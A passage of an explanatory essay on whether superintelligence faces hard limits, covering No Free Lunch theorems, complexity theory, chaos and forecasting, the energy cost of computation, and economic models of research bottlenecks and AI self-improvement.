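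In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that even if some problems are more likely than others, that fact alone does not determine which method to use. He has never denied that some methods work better in practice. Scientists usually test several methods on data they have held back and keep the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst one would work equally well. Preferring the best one therefore rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to write down.

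*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples, and exactly one nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0, the answer most people would guess. Each of the other 18 answers has the same share. Experience with earlier rules doesn't help, because learning which kinds of rule tend to be right is another learning problem with the same difficulty, so every learner has to start with some bias that did not come from data.

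Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a learner should favour rules that a short program can produce, given everything the learner already knows. The ideal learner weighs every possible program, which no real computer can do. They prove that another method can outperform this learner only to the extent that the method already contains information about the answer. This limits what any mind can learn from its data, but the proof doesn't show how far below that limit people are.

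The theorem does imply that a reasoner needs assumptions about the world before it can learn anything. People get theirs from evolution and education, and language models get theirs from their design and training. The theorem applies to humans too, so it cannot set a limit just above human ability. If it described our world, a great biologist would do no better than someone choosing experiments at random. Wolpert and Macready also count how many points a method tries but not how long each takes, so even in their setting, a machine that tries points a million times faster finishes a million times sooner.

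### Searches that double with every choice

If $n$ of $N$ points are good, a searcher with no clues needs $(N+1)/(n+1)$ tries on average to find a good one, according to Igel and Toussaint's formula. This formula gives the biologist's 500 tests for 1,000 explanations.

The number of possibilities can grow very quickly. Ten switches that are each on or off have about 1,000 possible settings, and every further switch doubles that. The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains that a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million, so a machine that is a million times faster can check every setting of only about 20 more switches in the same time.

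A person who checked one combination a second for a whole career of 60,000 hours could try every combination of 27 on-off switches. A machine that checked a billion billion combinations a second for a year could do the same for 84 switches. It would do more than 100 million billion times as much work to handle 57 more switches. For this kind of search, speed clearly has diminishing returns.

But a good problem solver looks for a shortcut instead of trying every setting. The best-known puzzle of this type, satisfiability, has a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A setting meets a rule if at least one of the three switches is in its named position. The question is whether any setting meets all the rules. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but every known method of finding one can take extremely long on some lists.

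Nobody has proved that this has to be so. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the set of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check that quickly. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. If they are equal, satisfiability has an efficient solution. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that they differ at 96 percent. Varun Kanade of Oxford, cited by 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, thinks that settling the question will take new mathematics.

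AI systems changed what was known about such problems twice in the autumn of 2026. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that no method for satisfiability could escape exponential growth, in which each extra switch multiplies the work by some fixed amount. A shortcut therefore exists, but it is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses (the switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

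In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate AI proofs, on the same day, of a statement called VP ≠ VNP, which is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for arithmetic. It concerns the permanent, a number that one calculates from a square table of numbers. The formula is that of the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, with all the minus signs changed to plus signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly. The proofs establish that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for permanents. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's version requires at least

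$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps for an $n \times n$ table, where $c$ is some positive constant, while the best known method takes about $2^n$.

This limit is proved for every machine, but it is far weaker than it sounds. If $c$ were 1, the formula would give a minimum of about half a million steps for a table with 1,000 rows and columns, which is fewer than it takes just to read the million entries. The best known method would need a number of steps with 302 digits. Theorems about how difficulty grows as problems grow without limit, whether hopeful or discouraging, can be almost useless for judging how hard problems of practical size are.

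People have nevertheless used such theorems to argue that superintelligence would change little. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out that computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still found molecules hard to simulate. On this view, problems get harder so quickly that a smarter machine can solve only slightly bigger ones. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks the argument into steps and disputes almost all of them.

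Gwern's best reply is that hardness theorems are usually about the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest trip for one problem of that size and proved that it is the shortest. Programs for satisfiability also handle real planning problems with millions of switches and rules. These problems have structure that a program can use, while somebody would often have to construct the worst cases on purpose.

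Naam's own example, protein folding, supports this reply. He noted that some versions of the problem are exponentially hard, but AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. A cell usually folds a protein within seconds or minutes, so the proteins that evolution has kept cannot be the hardest cases.

People can also accept an answer slightly worse than the best. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. According to Gwern, eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take enormous amounts of computation, and a delivery company has little reason to pay for it.

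Approximation also has limits, and AI has recently helped to establish them. One problem is to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A method from the 1990s always separates at least about 88 percent as many pairs as the best division would. Theorists had shown that no efficient method could guarantee a better percentage if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture were true. OpenAI's AI has now proved that conjecture, as *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes. But this limit, too, applies to a guarantee that covers every possible group, and a program can do better for most actual groups.

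Another way out is to change the problem. Gwern mentions warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people do. Complexity theory also deliberately ignores constant factors such as hardware speed, so two thinkers who face the same hard problem can still perform very differently. In a passage Gwern quotes, Aaronson notes that to overpower humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

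Gwern's argument is weaker for problems that someone designed to be hard, and codes are the clearest example. A common kind of encryption key has 128 bits, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about five trillion years on average to find the right one. Unless the code had a flaw, a superintelligence could not work out the key and would probably try to steal it, as intelligence agencies do. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, argues in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people once hoped for from P = NP, while codes stay secure. Scientific problems probably resemble delivery routes more often than codes, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones have a usable structure.

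### Chaos and irreducible error

Some questions stay out of reach even when the calculation is easy, because the answer depends on details that nobody can measure well enough. In a chaotic system, a starting error of $\delta_0$ grows exponentially at some rate $\lambda$, so after time $t$ it is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens at

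$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The forecast horizon $T$ therefore grows only with the logarithm of the measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision extends it by the same amount of time.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) illustrates the limits of prediction with billiard balls on a perfect table. If an error in the angle grows tenfold at each collision, every extra correct digit in the starting angle extends the forecast by one collision. With a starting error of one part in $10^{100}$, the forecast would fail after about 100 collisions. No one could forecast nearly that many, because tiny outside forces also matter. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that the gravity of people standing near the table makes the balls' paths uncertain after six or seven collisions. For molecules in a gas, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable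 universe has the same effect after about fifty.

How much chaos restricts a superintelligence depends on the system. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, since errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. Many meteorologists think that detailed forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks, and good forecasts already reach more than halfway to that limit. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow roughly threefold, so the limit has little practical effect.

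Many useful questions can also be answered without tracking every detail. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and a doctor doesn't need to know where each molecule of a drug will go. A system that reacts strongly to small disturbances can sometimes be easier to steer, because a small, well-timed push has a large effect. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was thinking of the weather and was too optimistic about it, but steering may have a different limit from forecasting.

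Human affairs are harder to forecast than billiards, and nobody has an equation for them. People also react to forecasts. *The Structure of Opacity* notes that a market forecast can move the market and a political forecast can change turnout. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible on many such questions. In a passage Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

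Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus give an early test. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the contest before. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

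The Cup result is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the contest wasn't limited to geopolitics and luck helps decide who comes first in any single contest with many entrants. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the tie, but one would also expect it if AI were improving quickly and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. Two small gaps in a row are slight evidence that progress has slowed near that level, but they cover only a few months.

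The arithmetic of forecasting makes a ceiling hard to see. Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has probability $p$, and a forecaster says $q$. A common way to score forecasts is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average, this comes to

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If the true probability is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent scores 0.22. Distinguishing that gap clearly from chance would take more than 300 independent questions of this kind. Two teams can therefore tie even though one is noticeably better, and both can be well short of perfect.

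Researchers could better test for a ceiling by giving increasingly capable models the same questions and news. If the scores stopped improving while the models kept getting better at other things, that would point to one. Researchers could also average the bots' forecasts with the professionals'. If the average did clearly better than either team, neither team could have been at the limit, because each would have lacked information the other had. A superintelligence might also read more sources than the professionals do, or commission its own surveys, and so lower the irreducible error. Forecasting is still the best candidate among these four topics for a limit close to human level, at least for elections and wars.

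### The energy a computation needs

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Imagine a memory that holds one bit as a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule on the left, whichever side it started on. One way is to take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. At temperature $T$, one molecule in a volume $v$ exerts a pressure of $kT/v$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. If the whole box has volume $V$, pushing the piston halfway takes work of

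$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT\ln 2$$

and all of it ends up as heat in the surroundings.

Any machine that erases a bit of memory must release heat, whatever its design. Erasing turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers its entropy by $k \ln 2$. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total entropy from falling, so the surroundings must take up at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules for each bit. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap as a one-bit memory, and found that the heat released approached this minimum as they erased the bit more slowly.

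Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and can perform about 4.5 million billion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which works out to $2.2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If an operation erases only the eight bits of an old result, the minimum is $2.3 \times 10^{-20}$ joules, about ten million times less. Real circuits erase many more bits during each operation, so the true gap is smaller but still large.

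A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so one such chip uses as much power as 50 brains. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged that $10^{15}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, but thought the right number could be a hundred times higher or lower. If the brain does $10^{15}$ operations a second, it uses about a tenth as much energy per operation as the chip. That energy is still almost a million times the minimum for eight bits, so physics also allows computing that is far more energy-efficient than the brain's.

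Engineers will probably run into practical limits first. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made from ordinary transistors could become about 200 times more efficient than they were in 2023. To do much more computation than that allows, a superintelligence would need another kind of hardware or more electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains.

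Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so even it does not limit thinking as such. Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its memory. Engineers call this reversible computing. In principle, such a machine could use as little energy per step as its builders wanted, but it would have to run slowly and use extra memory. It would also have to erase something whenever it corrected an error. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that can compete with ordinary chips.

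The energy limit does become decisive when each added bit doubles the search. Even at Landauer's minimum, an ordinary computer that tried every possible 256-bit key and erased just one bit for each would use as much energy as the sun gives off in about 28 billion trillion years. With a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the same energy would cover keys only ten bits longer. To break such a code, a superintelligence would need to find a flaw or a shortcut.

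Real intellectual work needs far less. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in February 2025 that a typical ChatGPT answer of about 500 tokens used 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, which is about 2.2 joules per token. A person who spent half an hour writing a text of that length would use about 10 watt-hours for the brain alone. So although the brain probably spends less energy on each operation, a language model can already produce a page of text with much less energy than a human writer. (This leaves out the energy for training the model, and for raising and educating the writer.)

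At Epoch's estimate of 2.2 joules per token, the 130 billion tokens that AI systems used in one recent mathematics project would take about 78 megawatt-hours, which is about what seven American homes use in a year. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the estimate is for an older model and energy use depends on the model's size and on how much text it has to process at once. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 8,000 dollars. A one-gigawatt data centre uses that much electricity in less than five minutes.

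## Economic models of research when thinking becomes cheap

If the electricity for a large mathematics project costs only a few thousand dollars, thinking could become very cheap compared with the other things research needs. Economists have long studied what happens when one input to production becomes plentiful and the others don't. Their models quantify Kelly's argument about experiments, with results ranging from a gain of about a third to unlimited growth, depending on a few assumptions.

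Amdahl's law is the simplest of these models. If a hypothetical ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven of testing, reducing the thinking time to zero would make the project only 10/7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

### How far thinking can replace physical work

Amdahl's law assumes that extra thinking never saves any testing. Economists use a more general formula that lets one input partly replace another. Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like pilots and planes. They are substitutes if one can stand in for the other, like gas and electric heating. Let $I$ be the amount of thinking that goes into research, $P$ the amount of physical work and $Y$ the output. With equal weights on the two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function is

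$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} I^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula is named for its assumption that $\sigma$ stays constant however much of each input there is.

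Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. The table shows output as thinking grows and physical work stays at 1.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in thinking raises output by 82 percent, and further increases add at most another 10 percent in total. Amdahl's law gives the same numbers for a project that is half thinking.

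Showing that the inputs are complements isn't enough to establish the pace claim, because the ceiling, $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, climbs steeply as the elasticity $\sigma$ approaches 1. At an elasticity of 0.9 the inputs are still complements, but the ceiling is 512, which is too high to matter much in practice. Diminishing returns don't establish the claim either, because each extra unit of thinking adds less than the one before in every row of the table, including the last, where output grows without limit.

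### Benjamin Jones's model of a research budget

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies a formula of this kind to a research team with a fixed budget. He divides the work towards some goal, such as a drug for a particular cancer, into many small tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. His machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress is

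$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\varphi} \left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\, dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever the team wants to improve, $r(j)$ is how much of task $j$ it gets done, and $\zeta$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ sets whether progress gets easier or harder as $Z$ rises. The strength of the bottlenecks depends on $\theta$, which equals $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, so a $\theta$ of $-1$ means an elasticity of 0.5. The team spends its money on people and machines wherever it does the most good.

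Jones uses the model to work out what Amodei called the "marginal returns to intelligence". For a small improvement in the machines, the return equals their share of the research budget. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, which leaves about a third for machines, so a 1 percent improvement in them would speed up progress by about a third of a percent. The machines' share shrinks as they get better, because the team spends less on the tasks they do well. It grows as they take over more tasks.

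For large improvements, let $s$ be the machines' share of the budget today and $h$ the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. If machines become unlimitedly good at everything they do, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{[h(1-s)]^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a machine share of one third, unlimited machine intelligence makes progress only 2.25 times as fast if people keep all their present tasks. Removing a third of the work, as in Amdahl's law, would make progress 1.5 times as fast. The team also spends the money saved on machine tasks on people, which multiplies the speed by another 1.5. But much of today's non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the speed-up drops to 1.44.

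The modelled speedup is much larger when AI also takes over human tasks. With unlimited intelligence, progress is 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of them, 9 times as fast if it takes over half, and 225 times as fast if it takes over nine tenths. In the last case, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task, and only a tenth as many tasks limit progress. Progress is therefore a hundred times as fast as it would be with unlimited intelligence if people kept all their tasks.

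Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds progress up tenfold, which is roughly how much growth accelerated in the Industrial Revolution. In his example, no level of intelligence is enough until AI can do about half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity gain machines need falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. If AI does 60 percent of the human tasks, machines must become about 100 times more productive, but at 80 percent they need only a tenfold improvement. If the elasticity were two thirds instead of a half, the threshold would fall to about 30 percent of the human tasks.

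Mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so Jones expects that a superintelligence could speed them up enormously. He expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. His own field, economics, provides a historical test. A computer can run a regression, a standard statistical analysis, on a million observations in seconds, when doing it by hand would take a lifetime. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast.

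In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones (2026) made the same point about telescopes and AlphaFold. Telescopes reveal far more than the naked eye can see, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. After AlphaFold has predicted a protein's shape, a drug developer still has many more steps to complete, most of them experimental. Jones admitted that it is hard to say how to measure progress in economics. Telescopes and AlphaFold each do one job extremely well, and his model predicts small gains from such tools, so they are poor guides to a system that could do most of a researcher's work.

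The share of tasks AI can do also depends on how reliable it is. A score of 98 percent is very good on an exam, but a rocket with 2 percent of its parts broken may not fly. People may therefore still need to check the tasks that AI nearly always gets right, and this checking can become the new bottleneck.

Even a small speed-up in research would make a large difference to living standards in the long run. Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than about 15 times.

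### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu use a similar formula for the whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They separate intelligence work, which someone could do remotely, from physical work. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. AI improves and gets cheaper much faster than machinery or buildings do, so they ask what happens when intelligence grows quickly and physical capacity hardly grows.

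If mental and physical work are complements, output levels off as intelligence increases. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In *Intelligence saturation*, an essay for general readers, Kording compares it to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely capable. The player would still miss some balls because their arms and legs would be no faster.

How high output gets before it levels off depends on the elasticity and on the weight $\tau$ that the formula gives to physical work. The ceiling is

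$$Y_{\max} = \tau^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\, P$$

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.2 in their main example. If both inputs start at 1, output can rise about elevenfold before it levels off. As the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the range they try, this ceiling falls from 32 to about 5. Even this version of saturation allows a very large change, since research with eleven times the output would hardly be near its usual pace.

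The effect on wages is less certain. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical jobs. This pushes wages down, but cheap and plentiful intelligence makes each worker there more productive, which pushes wages up. In the model's main example, wages first rise and then fall. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights in the formula because they produce this pattern, so the example shows a possible outcome, not a forecast. In the model, automation cannot lower wages unless the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so governments could monitor that share.

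The pattern also changes if the amount of AI keeps growing. If it doubles every six months, wages in the model rise and then level off. If it doubles only every two years and the elasticity is 1.33, wages fall until AI has taken over all intelligence work, and then grow without limit. An economy that can easily replace physical goods and services with virtual ones therefore gets more output from AI, but its workers may do worse during the transition.

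Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that saturation is already visible. Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time, and among the top 3 percent of earners, people with higher incomes score slightly lower on tests of mental ability. This evidence is weak because the Danish study covers early chatbots, which could do little on their own, and income is a poor measure of how much someone discovers.

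### Essential tasks and harder ideas

These models build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They start from William Baumol's observation that when one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its products get cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn a day, so food from farms now costs relatively little. But a restaurant meal still takes a cook and a waiter, much as it did fifty years ago, and restaurants now take a larger share of spending. Growth ends up depending, in the chapter's words, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

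Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. In their standard case, if research tasks are complements and machines take over some of them in a one-time change, the economy ends up richer but its long-run growth rate stays the same, because the remaining human tasks limit growth. If machines instead take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth can be permanently higher even with a constant number of researchers, who concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

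Once machines can do every research task, growth can explode. In a simple version, each new idea makes the next one easier to find, and knowledge $A$ grows according to

$$\dot{A} = A^{1+\varphi}$$

If $\varphi$ is 1 and $A$ starts at 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next takes a quarter, and the one after that an eighth, so $A$ becomes infinite after one unit. Real economies cannot produce infinite output, so the equation must stop applying at some point. The chapter also considers a superintelligence that improves its own thinking without limit while physical tasks remain essential, in which case its effect on the economy could be modest.

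Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They estimate that if machines had done only the tasks they did in 1950, American productivity growth between then and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Better machines helped mostly because people kept finding new tasks for them. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

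Charles Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold growth back. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American growth stayed at about 2 percent a year. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all intellectual labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19 percent. The equal-weight formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, but the gain would be 100 percent at 0.5 and about 400 percent at 0.7, so the pessimistic result is mostly due to the choice of elasticity.

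Even a large speed-up in research could fade if each discovery makes the next one harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and other fields. Effort rose steeply while progress stayed level or slowed. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research effort had to double roughly every ten years.

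If this continues, a one-time improvement in research speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose every doubling of $Z$ makes the next percentage gain eight times as hard. A sudden tenfold increase in research effort would at first make progress ten times as fast, but in the long run $Z$ would be only about 2.2 times as high as it would have been otherwise. Progress would stay fast only if the amount of thinking kept rising. AI may make that possible, since companies can add computers faster than universities can train scientists.

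### Raising the ceiling

Critics of these models mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute what the models hold fixed, including the elasticity itself. Jones and Tonetti point out that their value applies only while the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same. When firms can also hand new tasks to machines, capital replaces labour more easily. Similarly, a laboratory that gets a thousand new hypotheses but no new equipment can do little with them this month, but over ten years its researchers could design quicker tests, build better simulations and choose questions that need fewer experiments. An elasticity measured over a short period can therefore be much too low for predicting the next few decades.

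Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that innovators can choose what to work on. Companies have the strongest reasons to improve whatever holds them up most, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve every task in a predetermined way. Suppose that in the ten-year project, researchers with unlimited thinking find a way to do the seven years of testing in half the time. The whole project then takes three and a half years, which is 2.9 times as fast. If they cut the testing to a tenth, the project goes 14 times as fast. Amdahl's law holds in both cases, but the maximum speedup depends on how long the testing has to take.

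Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, whose number grows with investment instead of with the population. This would remove the main drag on growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, the slow improvement of human labour. Adding digital workers would help less with a shortage of laboratories.

Robots could ease that shortage by adding physical capacity. In Kording and Marinescu's formula, doubling physical capacity doubles the ceiling. The capital of American businesses grew 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years. If AI-designed factories and robots allowed physical capacity to double every two years, the ceiling would rise 32-fold in a decade. Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will improve so quickly, because their prices have fallen much more slowly than the price of AI. A reader of Kording's essay answered that poor software may be holding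 robots back more than poor hardware. If so, better AI would speed up physical work too, and the two inputs would grow at more similar rates.

The most radical reply is that machines will eventually do everything. A bottleneck that remains when machines do 95 percent of the tasks disappears when they do all of them, so results from partial automation are a poor guide to full automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues along these lines. It forecasts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. The two sides could disagree about that timing even if they agreed on the elasticity.

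Full automation would not remove every delay, though. A robot biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, and no budget can make a two-week cell culture finish in a day. Benjamin Jones's model measures how much of each task a budget can buy, so it leaves out the strongest part of Kelly's argument, which is about experiments that must follow one another. Amdahl's law accounts for those delays but not for ways a team could avoid them.

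### How well economists have measured the assumptions

The elasticity between thinking and physical work determines whether there is a ceiling and how high it is, but nobody has measured it for research. Kording and Marinescu write that they have "no direct measurement" and borrow 0.6 from studies of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 after surveying estimates for labour and capital that run from about 0.3 to 0.7. In the equal-weight formula, the ceiling is 1.35 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 5 at 0.7. There is also no strong reason to think that the elasticity is the same in a laboratory as in a factory.

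Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that team members' contributions were complements in every field, with a typical elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. This elasticity measures how far a brilliant scientist can make up for a weaker colleague, which may differ from how far thinking can make up for missing experiments.

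The history of computers is a less direct test. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of the economy's income should have grown as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing enormously. This fits an elasticity of substitution below 1. However, these figures are better evidence about the computers of those years, which needed people to direct them, than about AI agents that can take over whole tasks.

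Estimates of the share of tasks that AI can do go out of date quickly. Jones suggests using PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best system scored 21 percent in 2025, before AI agents improved a great deal. The test leaves out choosing what to study, and it covers only machine learning, which needs no wet laboratory. For their historical estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic".

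AI's productivity at a given task is easier to measure. A researcher can divide the number of correct solutions by their cost, for both AI and people. Economists also have good records of how fast physical capital has grown, but they can't tell from these records how fast it would grow if AI designed the factories.

Jones proposes measuring the elasticity with experiments that vary the amount of each input. Such a trial might give some laboratories more AI, others more equipment, and others both. The changes would have to be large. In the equal-weight formula, doubling the thinking alone raises output by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 40 percent if it is 0.9. A small trial could easily miss that difference, even though unlimited thinking would multiply output by at most 2 in the first case and 512 in the second. With ten times the thinking, the gains would be 82 and 194 percent.

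## Models of AI systems that speed up their own development

Jones's trial would be easier to run in AI research than in most fields, because researchers can experiment by running code in a data centre, without growing cells or building a particle accelerator. AI research also matters more to the pace claim than other fields. If AI systems can speed up the work that produces better AI systems, each gain could help to produce the next, as Good imagined.

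*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to expect AI R&D to be automated before most other work. Many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. A company can also use an improved model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper therefore concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone. Its definition of software includes algorithms, training data, code and working methods.

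Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

But those researchers would have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, which takes chips and time. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and the easiest ideas run out. Data is probably a smaller problem in AI research than in biology. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace, but AI agents can make their own data by trying changes and measuring which ones help.

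### When progress feeds on itself

Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If $R$ is research effort, then

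$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is above zero, a fixed human staff achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

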